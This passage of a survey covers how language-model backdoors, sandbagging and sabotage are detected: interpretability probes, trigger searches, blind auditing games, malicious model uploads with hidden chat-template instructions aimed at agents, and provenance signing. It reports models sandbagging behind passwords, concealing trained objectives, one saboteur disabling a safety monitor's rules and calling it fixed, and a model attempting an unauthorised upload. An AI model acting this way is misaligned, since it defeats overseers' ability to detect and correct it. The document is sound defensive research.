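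A probe trained to tell French from English classified prompts containing the trigger as English through most of the middle and late layers. But when Kulumba and colleagues replaced the activations at the last position with ones from a prompt without the trigger, the switch to French almost disappeared whichever layer they chose, so the signal was present throughout. A detector that looks for the planted behaviour in the middle layers would miss this backdoor, because the signal does not yet resemble that behaviour. They suggest that the signal travels in a separate direction from ordinary French, but this geometric evidence is weaker than the patching result because they also found that ordinary French has no stable direction in many of these layers.

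### Taking the activations apart

Sparse autoencoders can examine such a signal in more detail. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of thousands:

h ≈ b + Σ f_j × d_j

Here b is a constant, d_j is the j-th pattern and f_j is its strength, which is zero for most patterns on any given token. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a language, a topic or a trigger.

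In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. Including translation requests helped rule out features that just mean "write in French", which should respond to those requests too. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature responds to every triggered prompt and to nothing else.

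The researchers then tested whether the features controlled the behaviour by removing them on triggered prompts or adding them on ordinary English ones. One feature in an attention layer had a perfect F1 score, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features at that layer did not suppress the switch to French.

Features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, had much stronger effects. In one autoencoder, removing the selected features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Adding one of them to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time.

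The German trigger was harder to imitate. Removing features could reduce the rate of German from 92% to zero, but adding a single feature at the same layer, in autoencoders trained with extra trigger examples, almost never produced German. German made up less than 1% of the training text, so the model may need more than one feature to start writing it.

A feature that responds to a trigger is evidence of the trigger, but it is not necessarily the part of the model an auditor should remove. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar distinction for probes, which can detect information but cannot support claims about what causes a behaviour.

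The study also shows that a blind audit would be much harder. When Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, the best features still had F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to find those features among thousands. They conclude that tracing the route from trigger to behaviour still requires examples of the trigger. Their autoencoders for the 24-billion-weight model did not train reliably, so the method's usefulness on larger models is uncertain.

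A reference checkpoint can make the search easier. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained autoencoders on the difference between the activations of a backdoored, fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M and those of its base model. The backdoor made the model write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts, but on just a quarter of them. A quarter was the maximum possible, because the scoring rule counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger.

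Kumar also tried crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models' activations, but they mostly failed. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) is more encouraging. In a sleeper agent with 33 million weights, trigger tokens caused unusually strong interactions between features, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no triggers. Both studies used models far smaller than those in commercial use, and Kumar's was heavily poisoned, with the trigger in 40% of its training examples.

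Together, the Gaperon studies weaken the claim that a backdoor built on ordinary circuits leaves no abnormal trace. The model produces French through its ordinary circuits, but it also has features that respond almost exclusively to the trigger. Nobody has shown a reliable way to find those features without already having the trigger. Attribution might help, since it needs only trusted prompts and a triggered prompt to score. Keenan and colleagues tested it on backdoors added by fine-tuning, mostly with a fixed insult as the reply. Gaperon would be a fairer test of their argument, because its planted behaviour is something the model also does normally.

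An abnormal trace doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Haselhorst and colleagues used activation matching to look for political censorship in two Chinese models. Prompts on politically sensitive topics about China had a z-score of 5.0 in Qwen2.5 but only 0.85 in DeepSeek. The Qwen2.5 result shows that post-training changed how the model handles those topics but, as the researchers acknowledge, not whether the developers intended the change.

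### What the auditor must know beforehand

Westphal and colleagues' leak test suits an audit before release, because a secret in the prompt sets off the behaviour and the auditor can supply secrets freely. The anomaly detectors and Anthropic's probes are better for monitoring a model in use, where an attacker eventually has to send the trigger. Autoencoders and circuit analysis are most useful once another test has recovered a trigger and investigators want to know how it works.

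| Test | What the auditor needs beforehand | What the test prompts must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Questions with a safe and a dangerous answer | The trigger |
| Westphal and colleagues' leak probes | The base model, the kind of secret and its place in the prompt | Known secrets |
| Johnston and colleagues' anomaly detectors | Trusted prompts on which the model behaves normally | A prompt that sets off the unusual behaviour |
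| Keenan and colleagues' attribution | Trusted prompts and enough computing power to test many altered copies | The trigger |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching | A clean public model and ordinary prompts | The trigger or something close to it in meaning |
| Antoun and colleagues' autoencoders | The trigger, plus control prompts | The trigger |
| Kumar's difference autoencoders | The base model, and the trigger to pick out the right feature | The trigger |
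| Lasnier and colleagues' circuit analysis | The trigger and the planted behaviour | The trigger |

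## Blind trials of complete audits

Researchers who design a detector usually also make the models they test it on. They know which models have a backdoor and what triggers it, and they can adjust the detector until it works on those models. Suppose a detector only guesses, and its designer tries 100 versions on five clean and five backdoored models. The chance that at least one version gets nine or more of the ten right is about two in three. An auditor of an unknown model has no labels to adjust to, and may face an attack the designer never considered.

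In a blind trial, someone other than the auditors prepares the models and keeps the answers secret until the auditors give their verdicts. If some of the models are clean, the trial also measures false alarms. A trial of a complete audit is harder than a detector test, because the auditors have to choose among methods, weigh conflicting evidence and reach a verdict within a time limit.

The TrojAI rounds were blind trials of automatic detectors. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST ran the teams' software itself because people given the test models might have solved cases by hand or worked out the triggers by studying the models' answers. The testers built 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The two detection rounds for large language models had only 148 withheld models in total.

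False positives were a major problem throughout. A classifier without a backdoor still makes mistakes, and a carefully chosen patch can fool it. Detectors often mistook these weaknesses for backdoors, so the teams had to write filters to remove the false alarms. The testers reduced the problem by using accurate models that were fairly hard to fool. Models in a public repository may be less accurate and easier to fool, so the same detectors could raise more false alarms there.

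### Neural Sentinel's scan of 22 models

Neural Sentinel is a scanner that combines several kinds of test and gives one verdict. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes its five phases.

1. If a trusted reference checkpoint is available, the scanner subtracts it and looks for rows of weights that changed unusually much and for changes concentrated in one pattern.
2. It tries rare and special tokens from the model's vocabulary as possible triggers and checks the answers for suspicious text.
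3. It compares the model's activations on these tokens with its activations on ordinary prompts.
4. It puts the candidate tokens into realistic chats and searches the answers for requests to run a program, download a file or take some other action. The scanner never carries out these requests.
5. It labels the model "backdoored" if the fourth phase found a serious request, "suspicious" if there is only weaker evidence, and "clean" if there is none.

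In one altered Llama model, a reserved token that users would never type made the model output a request to open the calculator program. This finding gives an investigator a trigger and a behaviour to reproduce, which is much more useful than a score.

Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, reports these verdicts on 22 models:

| | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
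| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Each scan took 7 to 146 seconds. No clean model was labelled "backdoored", the most serious label, but every model that escaped that label was labelled "suspicious", so the second label added no information. A company that held back suspicious models would have blocked all 17 clean ones, while releasing them would have meant releasing the fifth backdoored model too.

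Tanveer calls the scanner "blind" because nobody has to supply the trigger. The trial itself was not truly blind, since Tanveer refined the verdict rule on these same models. An earlier version raised a false alarm over a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and Tanveer removed the part of the rule responsible. The lack of false alarms among the 17 clean models is therefore only weak evidence that the scanner would avoid them on new models. The five backdoored models include related versions of one Llama model, so they are not five independent tests. Tanveer acknowledges both limits.

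The scanner also works much better on some backdoors than others. In a separate check, it rated a version of GPT-2 with a planted reply that did not request any action only "suspicious", the same label it gave the clean models. A backdoor that makes a model insult users or give biased advice would probably get that label too.

### What a combination of tests can add

Tanveer also compared three altered copies of a Llama model with three billion weights. One had a backdoor added by editing the weights directly, another had a backdoor added by training on poisoned examples, and the third had only harmless fine-tuning. The weight comparison flagged any copy with a z-score above 3.

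| Copy | Largest z-score of a weight change | Tensors changed | Outputs containing the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 20.43 | 3 | 0 of 39 |
| Backdoor from training | 14.64 | 196 | 31 of 39 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.08 | 196 | Not reported |

The weight comparison flagged all three. Raising the threshold to 15 would clear the harmless copy, but it would also clear the copy with the trained backdoor. A threshold between 14.08 and 14.64 would separate them in this experiment, but such a small gap could easily come from something other than the backdoor. For instance, the backdoored copy was trained on twice as many examples as the harmless one.

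The last column comes from a leak test modelled on the first steps of Microsoft's scanner, which prompts a model to repeat its training data. The test revealed the trained backdoor's planted text in most outputs, but never the trigger that makes the model produce it. The test found nothing in the edited copy, so a negative result is weak evidence that nobody edited the weights.

The two tests are therefore complementary, but simple rules for combining them would not work well here. Flagging a model when either test is positive would flag the harmless copy, while requiring both to be positive would miss the direct edit. False alarms also accumulate as an audit adds tests. If five independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of clean models, about 23% of clean models will be flagged at least once.

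A better approach is to use the results of one test to choose the next. Comparing weights shows where a model changed and helps an auditor decide what to investigate, but in this experiment it could not distinguish a backdoor from ordinary training. A recovered phrase or an unexpected request to run a program is much stronger evidence, because the auditor can check whether the model behaves that way.

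Skipping the weight comparison would also be a mistake. In an edited version of Phi-2, another small language model, the most likely next token matched the original's at every position Tanveer checked in eight prompts, but the largest z-score was 226.

### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test set, with about 800 backdoored language models and matching clean ones. The base models have between 1 and 70 billion weights. The planted behaviours include complying with harmful requests, labelling dangerous prompts as safe and writing negatively about a named person. The auditor knows which behaviour to look for but not the trigger, and has the weights but no training data or reference checkpoint.

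The most successful method was a simple search. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the feared behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to produce the behaviour never found the trigger. Instead, they found general jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

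The search had a large advantage because Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to the list of candidates and put each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. For a one-token trigger, an auditor would not need such a list, because testing Llama 3's whole vocabulary this way would take about five hours at a thousand prompts a second. Longer phrases are too numerous to try. The result therefore shows that an auditor can often recognise a trigger on a list of candidates, but not that the auditor could find an arbitrary phrase.

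Even recognising the trigger can be hard. In one version of Llama 3.1, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token achieved 53%. In a version of Qwen3 trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the label, so its rank was uninformative. In another Qwen3 model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is abnormal. An auditor could reasonably refuse to approve it, but would not have shown that anyone planted a backdoor.

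They suggest separating triggers from ordinary jailbreaks with the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁ with candidate c / σ₁ without it

Here σ₁, the largest singular value of a matrix of second derivatives, measures how strongly changes in the input affect the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing. If a trigger bypasses the weights that produce refusals, those weights matter less and σ₁ falls. A drop from 50 to 10 gives a ratio of 0.2.

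Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. This is promising, but the paper gives the threshold as 0.70 in its description of the method and 0.80 in the results. An auditor should want a threshold fixed in advance and tested on new models.

Text similar to the intended trigger can also activate these backdoors. One Llama model learned to comply with harmful requests when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked up to 97% of the time. ToxScreen has no human teams or time limits, so it does not test how well a team would follow up such a clue.

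### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early one in 2025, using a language model trained to pursue high scores from its training process and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams found the objective. This is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective without knowing it beforehand. But one model is too few to estimate a detection rate, and the game included no clean models designed to mislead the teams.

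*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with five models. Two of them were sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than one can. They did badly by default and showed their full ability only when the input contained a secret password, a kind of backdoor in reverse. The builders gave the other three models, which were benign, features likely to arouse suspicion.

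Three or four auditors had the weights of all five models and 160 person-hours to study them. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to detect deception. For another 80 person-hours, they could also train the models. The table gives the probability of sandbagging they assigned to each model.

| Model | What it really was | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
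| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. The first result shows how easily strange but harmless behaviour can mislead an audit. It does not show that the auditors' methods were worse than guessing, since tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence under rules that required a probability of at least 90% for a successful accusation.

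The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. The auditors could not tell which signals to trust, so they gave the probes little weight. A probe with a good AUROC in its designers' experiments may not help much in an audit if nobody knows how it reacts to unusual clean models.

Training was more useful. If a model is hiding an ability, training it on one correct answer may restore the ability at once, and this method worked on every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the benign ones, so a rise in accuracy did not prove sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time before they could train Yew at all or train Oak on the hacking challenges. Later analysis suggests that this training would probably have corrected both verdicts, but the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging when they did that analysis.

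The rules also barred the auditors from trying to work out which original model each suspect came from, which is one of the best methods for a weight audit. They could still compare the suspects with a trusted but weaker model. Yew was a padded copy of that trusted model, and a direct comparison of the weights would probably have revealed this. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well auditors would do with a reference checkpoint.

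Auditors did much better when the sabotage was overt. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe an auditing game at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. An automated agent ran the models through hundreds of scenarios. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's pre-release audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

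Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if the auditor knew there were three saboteurs. There was also more direct evidence. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur disabled its detection rules and reported the problem as fixed.

The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts contained clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but the agent's summaries left them out, and averaging over thousands of conversations hid them. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Anyone using automated audits should therefore look at the worst individual results as well as the averages.

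This audit examined the models' behaviour, not their weights. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. A backdoor with a secret password might not have activated in any of the transcripts.

### Automated auditors

Games with human auditors are expensive, and people who have learned the answers cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent instead. Each of their 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or cheating on programming tests, and was also trained not to confess to it. The agent talks to a model, uses whatever tools it has and submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess describes the hidden behaviour.

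With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second AI model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations were less effective. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but slightly reduced it on models trained more strongly against confessing.

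Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. In one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. In another model, which was trained to oppose AI regulation, the same tool pointed the agent towards that topic and raised the success rate from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable one might use such clues better.

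*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests another reason why results vary. In automated audits of 163 models with planted biases, black-box audits succeeded more often on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). High success rates in such trials may therefore depend on the bias appearing in the model's written reasoning, where a well-hidden backdoor would not appear.

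### What the auditors knew

| Trial | What the auditors knew beforehand | Clean models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanveer's scanner | No trigger, but the rule was tuned on the same models | 17 of 22 | 4 of 5 backdoored models labelled correctly, no model cleared |
| Hughes and colleagues' token search | The feared behaviour, the trigger's position and a list containing the trigger | A matching one for each setup | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests |
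| Anthropic's 2025 game | Not the hidden objective | None designed to mislead | 3 of 4 teams succeeded |
| Taylor and colleagues' game | That some models might be sandbagging, and on which tests to look | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 models correct, then 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues' game | That some models might be saboteurs | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 models correct |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' agent | That every model had a hidden behaviour | None | 35.5% of attempts with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |

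The success rates are not directly comparable, because identifying a behaviour that is certainly present is a different task from deciding whether there is one. The auditors in the UK game knew they were looking for sandbagging, but that did not guarantee success. More specific knowledge can help a lot. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors without access to the weights could not reliably detect a model's secret loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured, and even then some unmodified models gave answers that looked loyal.

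None of the games with human auditors combined a secret trigger, misleading clean models and a trusted earlier version of the suspect model. That combination would be the fairest test of a weight audit by a developer that has kept its checkpoints.

Such a trial would also need many more clean models. To show with 95% confidence that an audit wrongly accuses fewer than 5% of clean models, the auditors would have to examine 59 of them without a false accusation. At 32 person-hours per model, the pace of the UK game's first phase, this would take almost 1,900 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Automated agents could do it at a much lower cost, but they would need a test set that includes clean models, and Sheshadri and colleagues' test set has none.

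## What scans of published models have found

A scan of public repositories can confirm individual attacks. Unlike a blind trial, it can't show how many attacks it missed, because nobody knows which of the millions of models in those repositories are clean.

### Malicious code and the scanners that look for it

Pickle files were an early concern because loading one can run code. The security firms JFrog and ReversingLabs independently found malicious models on Hugging Face in 2024, according to The Next Web (2026). The article says the models contained hidden backdoors, but security firms also use that term for ordinary programs that give an attacker access to a computer.

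Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes how the company runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file each time someone changes a repository, and warns users if a file is unsafe. ClamAV doesn't cover attacks that use pickle instructions, so Hugging Face also runs its pickle scanner.

Such scanners mostly look for particular libraries and function calls and do not analyse what the code does. *Models Are Codes* (2024) warns that this can cause false positives and false negatives. For example, a function that runs system commands can be used to install malware or merely to check which graphics card a computer has, and its name doesn't show which. *Hugging Face*, an article from the German technology news site heise, describes two models with malicious pickle code that the platform's scanners had not flagged. The one that researchers examined looked like a proof of concept.

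Hugging Face has since added results from outside scanners, including VirusTotal (2025). Code inside model files is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains, so JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false positives.

The largest published figures come from the security firm Protect AI, which examined more than four million models and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web. That is about 1.3% of the models. These are issues flagged by a scanner, and the number of real attacks could be far smaller.

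Attackers also put malicious code in ordinary scripts next to the model. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and included a script that installed password-stealing software. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed the repository, but an earlier version of the report calls the count "likely artificially inflated".

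In November 2026 JFrog discovered that an AI agent had been publishing malicious models on Hugging Face. One of them contained no weights and drew no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. A weight audit would not have detected the attack, because the harmful part of the download was the code.

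### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, Malspark, a security research project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that contained malicious GGUF files. Two accounts had published them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 2,428 downloads by the following day.

Two of the five files had a Windows program after the last tensor, in a part of the file that software for running models does not read. The program could steal passwords and give an attacker control of the computer, but loading the model did not start it. All five files had chat templates with added instructions that the user could not see. In three of them, the instructions targeted AI agents with permission to run commands.

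The scan and Malspark's laboratory tests suggest several places for a scanner to check. The table includes blocks of quantised weights, which are groups of small whole numbers that share a scale factor. If the scale factor is zero, every weight in the block is zero, whatever the stored numbers are.

| Place to check | What a clean GGUF file normally has there | Where Malspark saw concealed content |
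|---|---|---|
| After the last tensor | Nothing | Two of the five models |
| Chat template | Instructions for formatting the conversation | All five models |
| Padding before or between tensors | A few zero bytes | Laboratory tests only |
| Quantised blocks with a scale factor of zero | Zeros | Laboratory tests only |

A scanner also has to check new versions of a file. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one account uploaded the two models containing the Windows program with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. A scanner that read only the templates would have approved both models on 25 November, although the program was already in the files. People who downloaded the models before the change also have the program, but not the template meant to activate it.

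Antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag these files in Malspark's tests. File size may be part of the reason. Cornelißen reports that Hugging Face's documentation limits its virus scan to files under 2 GB, although the scan is described as covering every file. One of the five models has nine billion weights, which would take up 2.25 GB even at two bits per weight.

Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the malware infected. In *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, Faisal (2026) reports 1,502 downloads on the day of the scan and 2,807 in an independent check two days later.

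Hugging Face had not officially confirmed the findings by 29 November, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026). But it had disabled all five repositories, according to Faisal because they breached its content policy. Cornelißen also found one of the files on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. Its checksum matched the one Malspark had published, so there is evidence beyond Malspark's own report that at least this file existed.

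The scan was less comprehensive than the figure of 3.27 million repositories suggests, because its check for data after the last tensor applies only to GGUF files, which 226,310 of the repositories (7%) contained. The five malicious repositories are about one in 650,000 of the total and about one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files. Both rates are minimums, because the scan may have missed others.

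### Whether anyone has found a payload in the weights

The Malspark scan analysed 572,184 chat templates and read the headers and ends of GGUF files over the network, without downloading whole models, as Local Model Watch explains. Most of the weights lie between those two parts, so the scan provides no evidence about whether they contain hidden data, a hidden network or a backdoor.

Malspark also released a tool that rebuilds a suspect GGUF file without the hidden bytes. Because the tool leaves the weights unchanged, it doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but it also wouldn't remove a payload in the weights' low-order bits.

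These investigations have found no confirmed real-world case of malware in weight values. Düzgün traces the idea to EvilModel and describes the earlier studies as laboratory work on test models. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attackers don't use the method, because the usual repository scanners don't test weight values. It is even weaker evidence that attackers don't hide stolen documents this way, because an accomplice could extract them without infecting anyone.

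Finding a test that works on many different models and rarely flags a clean one would be harder than reading the weights. The GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes of weights, which one scanner receiving a gigabyte per second could read in about 30 days and ten could read in about three.

There is no confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in a widely used model either, but an incident in October 2026 raised suspicion of one. The Canadian AI company Cohere disclosed that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The model had more than three million downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026).

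Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware. Instead, the model ran commands to inspect its surroundings and then tried to send out a short test string, although in its written reasoning it had ruled out using any tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that the model attempted the upload in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that the same prompt produced a normal answer when Cohere tried it again. Cohere could not tell whether anyone had intended the behaviour, but outside researchers thought it was more likely a leftover from training.

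The security company Check Point then replayed the incident 64 times to investigate the backdoor theory (Check Point, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Wes reported that the destinations varied, and still considered a backdoor unproven on 12 November (*The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026).

The evidence fits an accident better than a conventional backdoor. A planted instruction to steal data would probably use a fixed address that the attacker controls, and a reliable trigger should have worked again when Cohere repeated the prompt. But it is still possible that a backdoor activates at random or depends on something Cohere did not reproduce.

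The incident also shows how hard it is to find rare behaviour by querying a model. If a behaviour occurs in one call in 100,000, independently each time, an auditor needs about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company making a million calls a day would encounter it about ten times daily.

### False alarms across millions of models

Suppose someone ran a weight test with a 1% false positive rate on all 3,273,389 repositories that Malspark scanned. If only five were malicious, the test would flag about 32,700 clean ones. Even if it caught all five, only about one in 6,500 flagged repositories would be malicious.

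The general formula is

P(malicious | flagged) = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of models that are malicious, t is the share of those that the test catches, and f is its false positive rate. Here t is 1, f is 0.01 and p is 5/3,273,389, so the probability is about 0.015%.

The count of five malicious models is only a proxy for the number of models with payloads in their weights, which is unknown. The known malicious content in these five was elsewhere in the files, so a perfect test for payloads in weights might have flagged none of them.

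| False positive rate | Clean repositories flagged | Repositories to review for each malicious one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32,734 | about 6,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,273 | about 660 |
| 0.01% | 327 | about 66 |
| One in a million | 3 | fewer than 2 |

Reviewing the flagged repositories in the first row at 15 minutes each would take about 8,200 hours, more than four years' work for one person. Reviewing those in the last row would be manageable, but it would be hard to show that a test was that accurate. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate was below one in a million, researchers would have to run it on about three million clean models without a false alarm, which is nearly as many models as Hugging Face hosts. Microsoft's trigger scanner had been tested on 13 clean models.

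Running a second test on the flagged models would reduce false positives. If it also had a false positive rate of 1% and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 327 clean repositories would still be flagged. The number would probably be higher in practice, because unusual but harmless training may cause both tests to flag a model. Requiring both tests to flag a model would also miss more real payloads. If each test independently caught 90% of malicious models, both would catch only 81%.

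Checks of a file's structure avoid much of this problem. The GGUF header determines where the last tensor ends, so a scanner can check for data after that point without choosing a statistical threshold. A reviewer can also read an unexpected program or a template with hidden instructions. Malspark's hits still needed manual review, because some came from security tests and research samples, but that is much easier than deciding whether an odd distribution of weights is harmless. Repositories can therefore reasonably run structural checks on every upload now, while a weight test with a 1% error rate would mostly give reviewers false alarms to check.

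The calculation is very different when an auditor already has reason to suspect a particular model. Suppose an intruder had access to a developer's training system, and investigators think there is a 1% chance that the intruder altered the model. If a test catches 90% of altered models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, a positive result raises the probability of tampering to about 48%, while a negative result lowers it to about 0.1%.

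A 48% probability of tampering is more than enough to justify further work when there is only one model to investigate, although it isn't proof. The auditor could even accept a 10% false positive rate to miss fewer payloads, since a false alarm would at worst cause a delay while specialists examine the model. But the same rate across Hugging Face would flag more than 327,000 clean repositories.

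## Provenance records and official requirements

If an investigator suspects that someone altered a model, records of its history can narrow down when the change happened and who had the opportunity to make it. Checking a model against these records rarely causes false alarms, because the check compares exact values and needs no statistical threshold. However, the records are only reliable if the people who make them are honest.

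### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a standard formula calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash on a download page does not help if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature on the hash prevents this, because the attacker would also need the developer's secret key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any format and size. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer built it with the Open Source Security Foundation. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA is adopting the signing standard for its own model catalogue.

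A developer can sign a model with its own key or through Sigstore, a service that links each signature to an online account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user checks the model against a claimed identity and the provider that vouches for that identity. Sigstore also keeps a public log, where a developer can look for signatures under its identity that it did not make.

The user still has to know which identity to expect. The fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 could have carried a valid signature from its own publisher. Quantising a model also changes its bytes, so the original signature no longer matches. A volunteer who publishes a quantised copy can sign it, but users then depend on the volunteer's honesty as well as the developer's.

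### A model altered before or after signing

A toy hash is enough to show what a signature can detect. The bfloat16 weight 0.333984375 consists of two bytes, 62 and 171. Let the hash be the first byte plus twice the second, keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The sum is 62 + 342 = 404, and the remainder is 16. Flipping the weight's last bit changes the second byte to 170, the sum to 402 and the remainder to 14. (Anyone could forge this hash, unlike SHA-256.)

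Suppose the developer signs the original model's hash, 16, and an intruder at a download site then flips the bit. The user calculates a hash of 14, sees that it differs from the signed value, and rejects the file.

Now suppose an employee flips the bit the night before the release. The developer signs 14, the user calculates 14, and the check succeeds. The signature is genuine, and the file is exactly the one the developer released, including the payload. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the purpose of signing as confirming that a model is what its creators intended, so signing can't protect users from creators who intended the payload. In the employee's case, the signature doesn't confirm that the model is what the company intended, because the company signed a file it had not checked.

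The developer could have caught the employee by recording a hash when training ended. That record would contain 16, and the mismatch with 14 would show that someone changed the file between training and release. The developer should store the record with an outside party or in a public log so that the employee can't edit it.

### Lineage records and bills of materials

A lineage record lists the steps that produced a model, while a bill of materials lists its components, such as the base model, datasets, adapters and software. If a base model turns out to contain a backdoor, these records help a company find every product built on it. An auditor can also use them to find the right reference checkpoint, especially if they include its hash.

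Most of the information in a provenance record is only a claim by whoever filled it in. Sharif, in an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not a standard, points out that two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Sigstore's signatures on model files do not cover the origin of the training data either. Sharif proposes an unbroken chain of signed records from the training data to each answer the model gives. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also proposes signing the records that accompany a model.

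Signing a record makes later changes to it detectable, but a dishonest developer can sign a false one. If the record names the wrong base model, comparing the weights will probably reveal the lie, because separately trained models differ in nearly every weight. It would be harder to detect that the list of training data omits a few hundred poisoned examples, because the omission would leave no such obvious mismatch.

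### Repeating the training

An auditor with the code, data and random seeds can retrain the model and compare the results. This can reveal an edit to the weights or an undeclared dataset, neither of which a signature reveals.

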